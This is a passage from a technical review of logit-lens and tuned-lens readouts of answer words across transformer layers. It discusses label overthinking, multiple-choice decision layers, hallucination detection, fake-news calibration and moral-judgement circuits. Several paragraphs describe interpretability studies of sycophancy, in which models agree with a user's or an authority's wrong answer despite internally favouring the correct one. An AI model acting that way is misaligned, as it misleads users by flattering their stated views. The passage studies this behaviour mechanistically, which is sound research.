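When questions have known answers, a researcher can apply a restricted readout at every layer and plot how often the right word scores highest. The curve is easy to misread because the readout may be predicting either the correct label or the model's verdict, which is the answer the model gives after its final layer.

At the final layer, the lens reproduces the model's output, so the readout matches the verdict whenever the model answers with one of the listed words. At earlier layers, if the readout is right on a share a of the questions and the model on a share f, their answers must differ on at least a share |a − f|. They can also differ when accuracy is equal. On 100 yes-or-no questions, each could get 60 right while they agree on only 20. To find out whether a layer already holds the verdict, a researcher has to compare the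 readout with the model's answers directly.

### Prompts whose examples carry wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues designed some prompts to make a model's verdict differ from the correct label. They gave 11 open models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, labelled examples followed by a new text to classify. The 14 datasets covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, and the candidate tokens were each dataset's label words, such as "Positive" and "Negative". Every example had its correct label in one condition, while in another the researchers swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labelled "Negative". They sampled 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, each with up to 40 examples.

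They scored the logit lens by calibrated accuracy, which applies the median cut-off described earlier. With k labels, the cut-off is the (k−1)/k quantile (the 75th percentile for four labels), and a readout with no information scores about 1/k. Because this method compares cases, even the full model's score can differ from the share of questions its written answers would get right.

With correctly labeled examples in the prompt, accuracy tended to rise with depth. With swapped labels, it followed the same path at first and then fell, which Halawi and colleagues call overthinking. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Removing every layer after the 16th raised GPT-J's average accuracy with swapped labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

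The size of the effect varies a good deal. The same step raised accuracy on swapped labels from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX. These gains are small relative to the standard errors of about 1.5 points. The researchers also stopped at different layers in different models, and for GPT2-XL they stopped at layer 30 in one analysis and layer 36 in another. If they chose these layers after seeing the curves, the gains are somewhat overstated.

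The late decline comes largely from attention heads, the units within a layer that copy information from earlier positions. Some heads in the later layers attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new text and raise those labels' scores. When the labels are wrong, this pushes the model toward a wrong answer. Removing five such heads from GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with swapped labels and prompts with correct ones, and lowered accuracy on the correctly labeled prompts by about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap.

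Halawi and colleagues used film reviews to test whether the model learns a new code in which "Negative" means positive, which would make it unfair to call its answer wrong. They replaced the two words with "A" and "B". With incorrect examples, intermediate layers did better than chance when the labels were the original words, but not when they were letters. The early advantage thus depends on what the label words ordinarily mean. A restricted readout may therefore work at an earlier layer with "Positive" and "Negative" than with arbitrary letters, because the model must first map each letter to an answer.

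The pattern also depends on the prompt's format. When the example labels were swapped, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers for 10 of the 15 film-review formats, but not for four others. The remaining format gave poor accuracy even with correct examples. Without calibration, readings from GPT-J's early layers were noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline, though stopping early still beat the full model on most datasets.

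*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found a case where this pattern is absent. It tested prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion, using 200 prompt pairs for each of three models between 2 and 70 billion parameters. It compared the log-odds of the answer token against its opposite between cases where the model contradicted the user and cases where it gave in. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between the two groups was largest at the final layer, with no earlier peak. Whether an intermediate layer is more accurate than the output therefore needs to be tested for each model and type of prompt.

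### Four-option questions

When nothing in the prompt misleads the model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions often rises abruptly. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to read the scores of the letters A to D in four models. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets and cut every question to four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

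They measured verdict and label separately. For the verdict, they took the letter the model ranks first in its final output and traced that letter's average rank among the four letters at each layer. An average rank of 2.5 is chance, and 1 means the readout already agrees with the output on every question. They define the hard decision layer as the layer where this average rank improves most. For the label, they counted how often the correct letter ranked first. The table gives their results for CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

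| Model | Dataset | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy | Rank of the verdict at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 25 of 36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
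| Granite-3.3-2B | CommonsenseQA | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.73 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | SuperGPQA | 33 of 40 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.74 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Mistral-7B | SuperGPQA | 20 of 32 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1.50 |

The two Qwen rows show why agreement with the model's verdict and agreement with the correct answer need to be measured separately. At layer 25, the readout matches the model's verdict almost perfectly on both datasets, but it is right only 40% of the time on SuperGPQA, compared with 87% on the other dataset. The SuperGPQA figure is low because the model knows little about graduate science, not because the readout is poor.

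Qwen fits the idea of a single decisive layer much better than the other models. In Llama, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rises by another 17 points after the supposed decision layer, where the eventual answer often still ranks second or lower. Mistral's accuracy is already 45%, well above chance, before its supposed decision layer. Defining the decision layer by the largest improvement picks out a layer even when accuracy rises gradually, so the evidence for an abrupt decision is the size of the jump. With 100 questions per dataset, the standard error is around 5 points, so the fall in Llama's accuracy on SuperGPQA from 0.41 to 0.32 could be noise. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether "before" refers to the single preceding layer or to an average over all earlier ones.

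The position of the jump was nonetheless fairly stable. It stayed at the same layer when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the number of options to three or five, and in seven of eight comparisons when they fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on the datasets. Changing the labels had a larger effect on the jump's shape. With the letters A to D, Qwen's accuracy on a science dataset was 0.70 at layer 25 and 0.72 at the end, while with the Roman numerals i to iv it rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between the same layers. How much the last 11 layers seem to contribute to the answer therefore depends heavily on which labels are tested. The researchers note that they did not count variants such as "b" or "second", which may carry the answer at some layers.

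*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* offers an explanation for why accuracy stays at chance before the jump. It uses the tuned lens to track how the answer options rank within the whole vocabulary, in four open models on four tasks. It does not score the readings against correct labels. In roughly the first half of the network, the answer options rise together to the top ranks. In the second half, their order changes until one settles in first place. Before then, the order often reflects a default. In Pythia-6.9B, "A" tended to lead in the middle layers on multiple-choice questions, and "positive" led on film reviews, on average, until the last layer.

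A readout restricted to the answer letters cannot show them all rising together relative to the rest of the vocabulary. If "A" scores highest on every question, the readout's accuracy equals the share of questions whose answer is A, which is about 25% in a balanced set of four-option questions. The accuracy curve can therefore stay flat at that level while the model is making progress on the task.

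The researchers also checked for the two stages without a lens. They took the hidden state at the answer position of a film-review prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model was processing a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a later one. By that later depth, the state determines which kind of answer the model will give, though the experiment does not show when the model picks a particular answer.

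The tuned lens predicted the point of change well in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, its prediction was too late because the method marks the change only once the permitted options fill the top ranks, and "neutral", which was not an option, took one of those ranks. In multiple-choice questions, one of the letters sometimes appeared in the top ranks in lower case. Restricting the readout to the permitted words would have excluded "neutral", but it would also have excluded the lower-case letter unless the list included it.

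### True-or-false statements

Lee and Yoshinaga's *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, a March 2026 conference paper that was not peer reviewed, combines readings from many layers. They asked six models whether each of 6,084 statements was true or false. At each layer, they recorded the logit-lens scores of six groups of tokens, for "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". Each group contains the capitalized, upper-case and lower-case forms of its word, with and without a leading space, and its score is the mean of their logits. A small neural network takes the six scores from every layer up to a chosen one and predicts whether the statement is true. The network is trained on five subject areas and tested on a sixth.

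The table compares this network's accuracy with that of the model's own answers and of SAPLMA, an earlier classifier that uses the whole hidden state at its best layer.

| Model | Model's own answers | Scores of six word groups | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.8% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.9% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.9% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
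| Qwen3-4B | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.8% |

The scores of a few words keep most of the information the classifier can extract from the full state, with at most 192 numbers per statement in Llama-3.1-8B instead of the 4,096 in one hidden state. The accuracies in the table make the method look more useful for detecting hallucinations than it is. The network predicts the label, and a user would flag any answer that contradicts the prediction. With only two possible answers, the decision to flag or not is right exactly when the prediction is right, so the detector's accuracy is the figure in the table. A detector that never flags anything is as accurate as the model's own answers, and the method improves on that by about one point or less in the three most accurate models.

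In Llama-3.2-1B, the gain is 23 points. That model's verdicts are almost useless, yet its word scores separate true from false statements moderately well. This may be because the model consistently leans towards one answer, a bias that a trained classifier can correct but that remains in the model's own output. Lee and Yoshinaga do not report a comparison between the network and a fitted cut-off on the final-layer margin, which would show how much the intermediate layers add.

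Lee and Yoshinaga also plotted the ranks of the words in Llama-3.2-3B. When the model answered correctly, the words for its answer ranked well above those for the opposite answer. When it answered wrongly, the gap was narrower and varied more. The affirmative words also rose at earlier layers than the negative ones whether or not the statement was true, much as "positive" did in Pythia. They conclude that the model affirms by default and needs more layers to reject a statement. A lens that favours affirmative words at those layers would produce the same pattern, so their conclusion needs checking with a second lens.

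### Real and fake news, with and without the restriction

The studies above report their main results from one kind of readout, but Singh and colleagues compare two in the same experiment. They asked LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles were real or fake, with A and B as the possible answers, and applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt. The test articles came from three benchmarks: 90 from PolitiFact, 1,584 from GossipCop and 1,500 from LUN.

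Their main readout takes the top token in the whole vocabulary as the answer and its probability as the confidence. Their other readout considers only A and B. To check whether the confidence is justified, they sort the readings into ten bands by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of readings. This average is called the expected calibration error. An error of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every band, so that, for example, readings with an average confidence of 80% are correct 80% of the time.

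With the full vocabulary, accuracy on the original articles stays near zero until about layer 22 of 32 and then rises. Confidence exceeds accuracy for a few layers and drops at the end. Final accuracy and calibration depend on the benchmark. LLaMA ends with 86.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.016 on LUN, but with 59.6% and 0.173 on GossipCop.

The researchers then tested rewritten versions of the articles. GPT-3.5 had restyled the fake ones to read like CNN or *The New York Times* and the real ones to read like tabloids, while keeping their claims. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value on average, and calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. Under the most damaging set of rewrites, accuracy was between 31% and 41% in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, which is worse than guessing at random. On LUN, confidence in the upper layers still stayed near 0.95.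 The final-layer readout still matches the answer the model is about to give, but that answer is now usually wrong, so high confidence in the readout is little evidence of whether the article is real.

A separate comparison paired articles with rewrites in a single tone. Objective or neutral rewrites changed calibration error by −0.03 to +0.10, while sensational or emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. Singh and colleagues suggest that the alarmist tone makes every article resemble fake news. They acknowledge that such rewrites might hurt performance on any task, and that ruling this out would require a test such as sorting the same articles by topic. All the rewrites also came from one generator.

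The two readouts gave nearly the same results at the final layer, as the figures for LUN show.

| Calibration error on LUN | LLaMA-3-8B, full / restricted | Qwen2.5-7B, full / restricted | Mistral-7B, full / restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 0.016 / 0.021 | 0.070 / 0.096 | 0.048 / 0.101 |
| Change after sober rewrites | −0.016 / +0.007 | +0.100 / +0.117 | +0.078 / +0.102 |
| Change after sensational or emotional rewrites | +0.316 / +0.345 | +0.404 / +0.377 | +0.262 / +0.305 |

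Across the study, the readouts differ by at most about 0.05 on the large effects. They can give opposite directions for the small effects, as they do for LLaMA on sober rewrites, and Singh and colleagues base no claims on those.

This agreement is expected at the final layer. A model about to answer with a letter assigns nearly all the probability to the two letters, so discarding the other tokens changes little. The result supports using either readout on the model's output, but it provides no evidence about the middle layers, where the candidate mass is likely to be low and the choice of readout could matter much more.

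Accuracy on a question with two answers can be near zero only because the full-vocabulary readout counts every ordinary word as a mistake. At layers where this happens, a readout restricted to A and B would score about 50% if the letters were in random order, and more if they were already in the right order. The full-vocabulary curve would look the same in both cases. The climb at layer 22 therefore combines the letters overtaking ordinary words with the correct letter overtaking the other, and the study does not separate these two changes.

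The multiple-choice results suggest that restricting the vocabulary may make a model's answer readable slightly earlier. Restricted accuracy jumped at layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Mistral-7B, a few layers before the answer letters emerged from the full vocabulary in the closely related models of the fake-news study. This is only rough evidence because the tasks differ. The gain also seems limited, since restricted accuracy was mostly close to chance before the jump. Running both readouts at every layer on the same articles would settle how much earlier the restricted one works, and would take very little computation.

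### What rising and flat curves can show

A rise in accuracy at some layer means that the lens's scores for the chosen words have begun to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The model may have reached its decision at an earlier layer, in a form that the lens does not translate into those words, and the rise may mark only the conversion of that decision into output tokens. The reading may also change in later layers, as in GPT-J, where a fairly accurate reading at layer 16 gave way to a less accurate one.

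Locating a decision requires changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) does this in its study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. It first traces the probability of each answer option through the layers, with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. It uses these probabilities only to choose which layer to test, the one where the two sets of predictions differ most, and then transfers the hidden state at that layer from one run to the other.

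A flat early curve is just as ambiguous, and the lens can cause part of the flatness. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares two lenses on 204,800 tokens of text in a 12-layer model, counting how often the top token is the correct next one. At the seventh layer, the logit lens is right 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%. At the last layer, both score 39.0%. Both lenses read the same hidden states, so the difference comes entirely from the lens. However, some of the tuned lens's lead may come from its constant term, which cannot help it tell one yes-or-no question from another.

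Two studies of sycophancy draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of flat curve. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) adds a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a wrong answer attributed to a board-certified physician, and plots the probabilities of the correct and hinted letters at each layer. The hinted letter becomes and remains more probable than the correct one from layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma-2-9B and 29 in Qwen3-8B. In earlier layers, the curves stay close to those from prompts without a hint, and the paper concludes that the authority has no measurable effect there.

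*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with probabilities restricted to four options. The probability of the correct answer rises sharply after layer 16 on plain prompts, as does that of the user's wrong answer when the prompt contains the user's opinion. But the paper reports that the opinion enters the last token's hidden state earlier, in a form that does not align with the answer tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix. It might be, for example, a pointer to the user's preferred option, which later layers convert into a letter. The logit lens cannot detect such a pointer, so "no measurable effect" in the other study may not mean that there was no effect.

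Early readings can also carry information about whether the verdict will match the label. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers on lens features from single layers to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question would be correct. Features from early layers worked about as well as those from later ones, and neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens was consistently better. This does not imply that the answer itself is present early, because a classifier can learn to recognize hard questions without any information about which answer is right.

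## Tests that separate meaning from surface words

A readout can agree with the labels on a test set even if the model has not classified the prompts by meaning. Suppose a lens scores "yes" above "no" on most prompts about safe things, and "no" above "yes" on most prompts about dangerous ones. The model may be distinguishing safe things from dangerous ones, or it may be responding to a cue word, such as "poison", that appears mainly in the dangerous prompts. Label bias in the model or the lens can also raise accuracy if the favoured word is usually the right answer.

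As a rough model, the margin is a sum of these influences:

m = s·c + u + b + ℓ

Here c is the content term, which is positive if the model judges the thing to be safe. The sign s is +1 when "yes" means safe and −1 when "yes" means harmful. The effect of cue words is u, the model's bias toward "yes" is b, and the lens's bias toward "yes" is ℓ. Researchers cannot separate these terms using a single margin, so they change the prompt, the answer words or the lens in a way that should alter only some of the terms.

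### What each test can exclude

| Test | Excluded if the result survives | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue word | A reaction to that word | A reaction to other words that go with the label |
| Paraphrase the content | Dependence on one phrasing | Topic words common to all versions; a preference for one answer word |
| Reverse the question | A constant preference for "yes" in the model or the lens | An effect of the new question's wording |
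| Swap the answer labels | A preference for a letter or a place in the list | A cue word in the content |
| Replace the answer words with synonyms or translations | A peculiarity of one token | A cue related in meaning to all the answer words |
| Compare matched prompts | Any constant effect of what the prompts share | An effect of the edited words |
| Use random token pairs | The possibility that almost any two tokens would do | The possibility that other related words would do as well |

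A cue word can produce a false success only if it occurs more often with one answer than with the other. If the cue was the prompt's instruction to make a judgement, removing it may weaken the readout simply because the model no longer makes one.

Changing the answer words tests whether the result depends on one row of the unembedding matrix. If the margin between "yes" and "no" separates safe from dangerous prompts, the margin between "correct" and "incorrect" should too, as should the margin between a French pair in a model that handles French. A failure is less informative than a success, because the model may be unlikely to use the new words in that context.

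Random token pairs provide a baseline for the AUC. The researcher scores the same hidden states with, say, a thousand random pairs. The average AUC will be near 0.5, but individual pairs will vary, especially when the two groups of prompts differ in topic or length. A random pair has no correct direction, so an AUC of 0.2 counts as the same degree of separation as 0.8. If one random pair in ten separates the prompts as well as "yes" and "no" do, the readout provides little evidence of a judgement.

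### Reversing the question

Suppose that the question "Is it safe?" gives a margin of +0.9 and "Is it harmful?", about the same thing, gives −0.3. Leave out cue words for the moment and combine the preferences of the model and the lens into one term, p = b + ℓ. Then

c + p = 0.9 and −c + p = −0.3

Half the difference between the margins is c = 0.6, and half their sum is p = 0.3. The additive model thus assigns 0.6 to content and 0.3 to a preference for "yes". The first margin alone corresponds to a restricted probability of 0.71 for "yes", and the content term alone to 0.65. Other invented margins give different results:

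| "Is it safe?" | "Is it harmful?" | Content | Preference for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| +0.9 | +0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| +0.1 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

In the second row, "yes" scores higher on both questions, so the two readings contradict each other, but the margins lean slightly towards safe. The third row shows only a preference for "yes". The first and last rows have the same content term, but a researcher who asked only "Is it safe?" would see a clear "yes" in one and almost no preference in the other.

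The calculation fails if the two questions differ in more than their sign. The word "harmful" may itself shift the margin towards "no" by some amount k, whatever the question is about. The content term then becomes 0.6 − k/2 and the preference 0.3 + k/2. With k = 0.4 the content term falls to 0.4, and with k = 1.2 it falls to zero. The questions may also set different standards. A kitchen knife can be less than perfectly safe without being harmful, so a model could reasonably answer "no" to both.

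A second item helps to check this. Suppose a dangerous item gives −0.5 on "Is it safe?" and +0.9 on "Is it harmful?". Subtracting its margins from those of the original item gives +1.4 on the first question and −1.2 on the second. Any constant effect of a question's wording cancels in these differences, and under the additive model they should be equal and opposite. Here they nearly are, so the items differ in content by about 1.3. The check measures only the difference between the items, not how safe either one is.

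Additivity also fails if the model falls back on "yes" only when it is unsure, because the preference then depends on the content. The normalization's divisor r also introduces error because it varies between prompts. If r were twice as large on the second question, that question's margin of −0.3 would correspond to −0.6 on the first question's scale, and the estimates would change to 0.75 for content and 0.15 for the preference.

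The result also depends on the layer. At some depth, the hidden state may represent the thing as safe before the model has combined this with the question to produce "yes" or "no". Both questions would then give similar margins, and the content term would be near zero. A content term of zero therefore means only that the answer words do not yet express a judgement at that layer.

### Permuting the answer labels

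The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice questions, where a model may favour the letter A or the first option in the list. The researcher can rotate four answers through the letters A to D, so that each answer has each letter once, and then average each answer's four scores. If a score is the answer's content score plus a bonus for its letter, every average includes the same mean bonus, so the letters don't affect the ranking.

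Each score must be matched to an answer rather than a letter, because the letter that stands for an answer can change between versions of a prompt. *PACT* (2026), a method for training models to answer with a single token, records which answer each letter or other code stands for in every version, then puts the scores back into one fixed order before computing any loss or metric. A researcher can then count how often the chosen answer changes when only the letters have changed. *PACT* also uses versions of a prompt with one key sentence of evidence deleted to test whether the answer depends on the evidence.

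When the letters in a list are in alphabetical order, rotating the answers changes each answer's letter and position together. To separate these two cues, a researcher can shuffle the letters while the answers stay in place, and then shuffle the answers while each keeps its letter. This matters because models may represent a choice by its position. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as a two-stage computation in which the model makes a decision and then binds it to a symbol. The paper reviews earlier work that found attention heads attending strongly from the last token to the correct letter. These heads may encode which item in the list the letter belongs to. The paper also reviews another hypothesis, that the model first identifies the answer's place in the list and then looks up the letter at that place.

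If this account is right, the model could make its decision first and look up the matching letter later, at the jump that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found in the ranking of the option letters. Shuffling the letters would help test this. If the third option is labelled A, a state that encodes only "third" should not favour A until the model looks up the letter.

### Matched prompts and the token at the reading position

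Davide and Collovà's matched controls subtract the margin of one prompt from that of a close match. Apart from differences in normalization, subtracting the hidden states first gives the same result:

m₁ − m₂ = (w_yes − w_no) · (h₁ − h₂)

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) applies this subtraction to the whole vocabulary. The method multiplies the difference between two hidden states by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. In Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), the ordinary logit lens gives words such as "not" and "more" for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting the second state from the first gives "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 onward, and the reverse subtraction gives words about pets.

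The method is very sensitive to the token at the reading position, so swapping in a near-synonym that barely changes the meaning can hide the contrast under study. Tuomi shows this with a sentence about an afternoon spent either reading a novel or watching a lecture, which the writer found extremely "boring" or "dull". When both versions end in "dull", the difference gives "novels" and "literary" on one side and "lectures" and "students" on the other from the middle layers on. When one ends in "dull" and the other in "boring", word endings such as "-ers" and "-ly" dominate, and the context appears only in layers 30 to 32. At the first layer, the difference vector is about 30 units long with the mismatch and only 3 to 5 without it.

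Differences at the start of a prompt also distort the reading, because the vector at the first token is about 20 times as long as the others (941 against roughly 45 at layer 8). When only one of the hot-dog prompts began with "the" instead of "The", the best food word fell from rank 3 to rank 12 at layer 20, though the reading recovered by layer 24.

A yes-or-no prompt easily meets these conditions if both versions start with the same few words and end with the same "Answer:". A paraphrase that changes the last word before the reading position fails them. The researcher may not notice this mismatch in a restricted readout, which shows only two scores, not the stray word endings that would reveal it.

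The predicted next token also affects what a comparison between two prompts shows. At "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is" for both prompts, so subtracting one reading from the other cancels that prediction and leaves words about places on one side and money on the other. One token later, at "is", the difference gives "Tokyo" and "yen", because the readings now contain two different answers. For a yes-or-no question, the difference shows the verdict if the two prompts have opposite verdicts. If the verdicts match, they cancel, and the difference shows what else separates the prompts.

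One pair of prompts usually differs in several respects. Tuomi therefore compares "hot dog" with "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog" and averages the differences, so that anger, size and tameness tend to cancel while edibility remains. Averaging N differences shrinks the incoherent remainder by a factor of √N. He also gives a threshold for when a component that points along one token's direction becomes visible among the top tokens:

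f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

Here f* is the component's share of the vector's squared length, V is the size of the vocabulary and d is the length of the vector. With 50,000 tokens and 2,560 entries, the threshold is about 0.9%. A two-word readout can pick up weaker components, because each word has to outscore only one other word instead of 50,000. For the same reason, a small accidental component can determine the margin, and only repeated matched comparisons will show that it was accidental.

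Tuomi selected his examples from several hundred readings, so they show what the method can do but not how often it works. The same applies to a case from Gong and colleagues, who read the same phrase in two conversations. The concept "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when the speaker was being sarcastic and 4,930th when the speaker was sincere. The phrase cannot explain the difference, but other words in the conversations could.

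### Moral content or the word "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) combines most of these controls. It starts from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". A component that affects the answer could be responding to moral content, to any judgement of conduct, or just to the word "morally".

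To separate meaning from surface words, the tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In each pair, one phrase describes a better thing than the other does. Some pairs differ morally, some by another standard of conduct, and some only in how good the thing described is.

| Category | Example (better / worse) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
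| Prudential | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Epistemic | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

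Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with the researchers about which version was better and whether the difference was moral, normative but not moral, or neither. The mean moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the 107 non-moral normative pairs. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and analyses before running any model on the new pairs.

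The tests covered 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them received plain text without a chat format. Each phrase appeared in two main frames, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". The answer score is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative words. The gap is the score of the better version in a pair minus the score of the worse one. It measures the model's judgement of the pair and cancels any constant preference for positive words.

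Removing "morally" could also have removed the request for a judgement. In an early test on Llama-3.2-1B without that word, evaluative words received only 2% to 16% of the probability. Liga and colleagues therefore put two fixed sentences before each phrase, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad. This raised the share to between 31% and 63%.

They also ran prompts without these sentences, with only "is" after the phrase. The 28 answer words then shared only 2% to 3% of the probability, but the summed margin between positive and negative words still favoured the better version in 94% to 97% of pairs, depending on the category. This is direct evidence, at the model's output, that a restricted comparison can be right when the candidate words have very little of the probability.

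#### The heads behind the judgement

Liga and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that produce the judgement. They ran the model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they selected ten heads using an earlier set of moral pairs, then measured those heads' share of the combined effect of all heads on the new pairs.

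The share was similar for moral and other normative pairs, with a ratio of 1.00 with the cue (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). With the cue, replacing the ten heads' outputs with their averages removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on other normative pairs. Without the cue, it removed 18% and 21%. The heads therefore belong to a general evaluation mechanism, used for moral judgements as well as judgements about manners or hedges.

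Whether most heads in Llama-3.2-1B appear to specialize in morality depends on the control prompts. The average head had 2.25 times as much effect on moral pairs as on the original controls, which described neutral things and ended in phrases such as "is typically". The ratio was only 1.03 when the controls were normative pairs that also ended in "is morally". If a control differs in its frame or answer words as well as its content, the comparison cannot show which difference caused the effect.

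The researchers also removed evaluative words from the prompt and the answer. They asked the model to choose between the two versions in each pair, labeled A and B, then asked again with the options swapped. Subtracting the margin between A and B in one order from the margin in the other cancels any bias toward one letter. The models chose the better version in a median of 90% of pairs.

Removing the ten heads reduced the gap on moral pairs by 24%, compared with 5% for random sets of ten heads. But it reduced the gap more than each of the 20 random sets did in only 6 of the 14 models, and in two models the gap grew. So the heads that matter for judgements expressed in words like "good" and "wrong" matter for a choice between letters in only some of the models.

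#### Sparse features follow the cue word

The cue word had a much larger effect on sparse features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers often name features after the prompts that activate them. Liga and colleagues used 14 of these feature sets, from seven of the models, and selected the features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts. They then swapped the last words of the two kinds of prompt. In one set from Llama-3.2-1B, the average activation of 91 selected features was as follows.

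| Content of the prompt | Ending in "morally" | Ending in a neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Changing the last word has a far larger effect than changing the content. The two effects are not additive, since moral content adds 0.054 when the word is present and only 0.006 when it is absent.

The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 sets. With the cue, the features responded to descriptive phrases at 70% to 99% of their level on moral phrases. Without the cue, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its former value. Relative to "morally", the median activation on moral phrases was 0.79 with "ethically", 0.50 with "socially", 0.31 with "logically" and 0.16 with no cue. It was only 0.18 when "Morally speaking" opened the sentence. The features mostly respond to the word at the position where the researcher reads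 them, which agrees with Tuomi's result for the current token.

These results may not describe the models' full hidden states. With the cue, 13 of the 14 feature sets reproduced the difference between the two versions of a pair less accurately than a prediction of no difference would have. The part of the state that the features miss could contain moral content.

### Reading the moral category without the cue

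Liga and colleagues found such content with a Jacobian lens restricted to a few category words. They fitted the lens for the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia articles (50 for the two Llama-3.2-3B models). They read the last position of the frame without "morally", which asks whether something is good or bad without naming a standard. The category words were "morality" and "ethics" for moral pairs, "prudence" and "safety" for prudential ones, and similar words for manners, taste and evidence.

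At the best layer, 60% to 90% of the way through the model, the lens's probability for the moral words separated moral pairs from other normative pairs with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. The AUC passed 0.75 between 20% and 50% of the way through. Among the five standards, the Llama and Qwen models gave the annotators' standard the highest probability for 77% to 89% of 159 pairs at the best layer, compared with 20% by chance. At the output, this fell to between 31% and 67%, because by then the model is about to produce an evaluation. The two Gemma models did best at the output, with 47% and 75%. Picking the best layer after seeing the results makes all these figures somewhat optimistic.

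Adding the word "morally" made the moral words score highest among the standards for nearly every pair, regardless of its subject. Their scores still ranked moral pairs above other normative ones, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.96. A cue that raises the moral words' scores on all prompts makes the highest score unreliable for choosing a standard, but it mostly preserves how the prompts rank against each other.

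These readings come from prompts without the cue, so they can't be a reaction to the word "morally". They could still reflect topic, because moral pairs mention children, theft and cruelty more often than pairs about hedges do. To test this, the researchers wrote 35 twins, which are pairs of minimal pairs with the same scenario and the same edit. Most twins differ only in who bears the consequence, as in "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" versus "your own seatbelt". When asked what each phrase is a matter of, the models gave the moral words more probability for the version that affects others in a median of 84% of the twins. A linear probe trained on the main pairs chose that version in about 90% of them.

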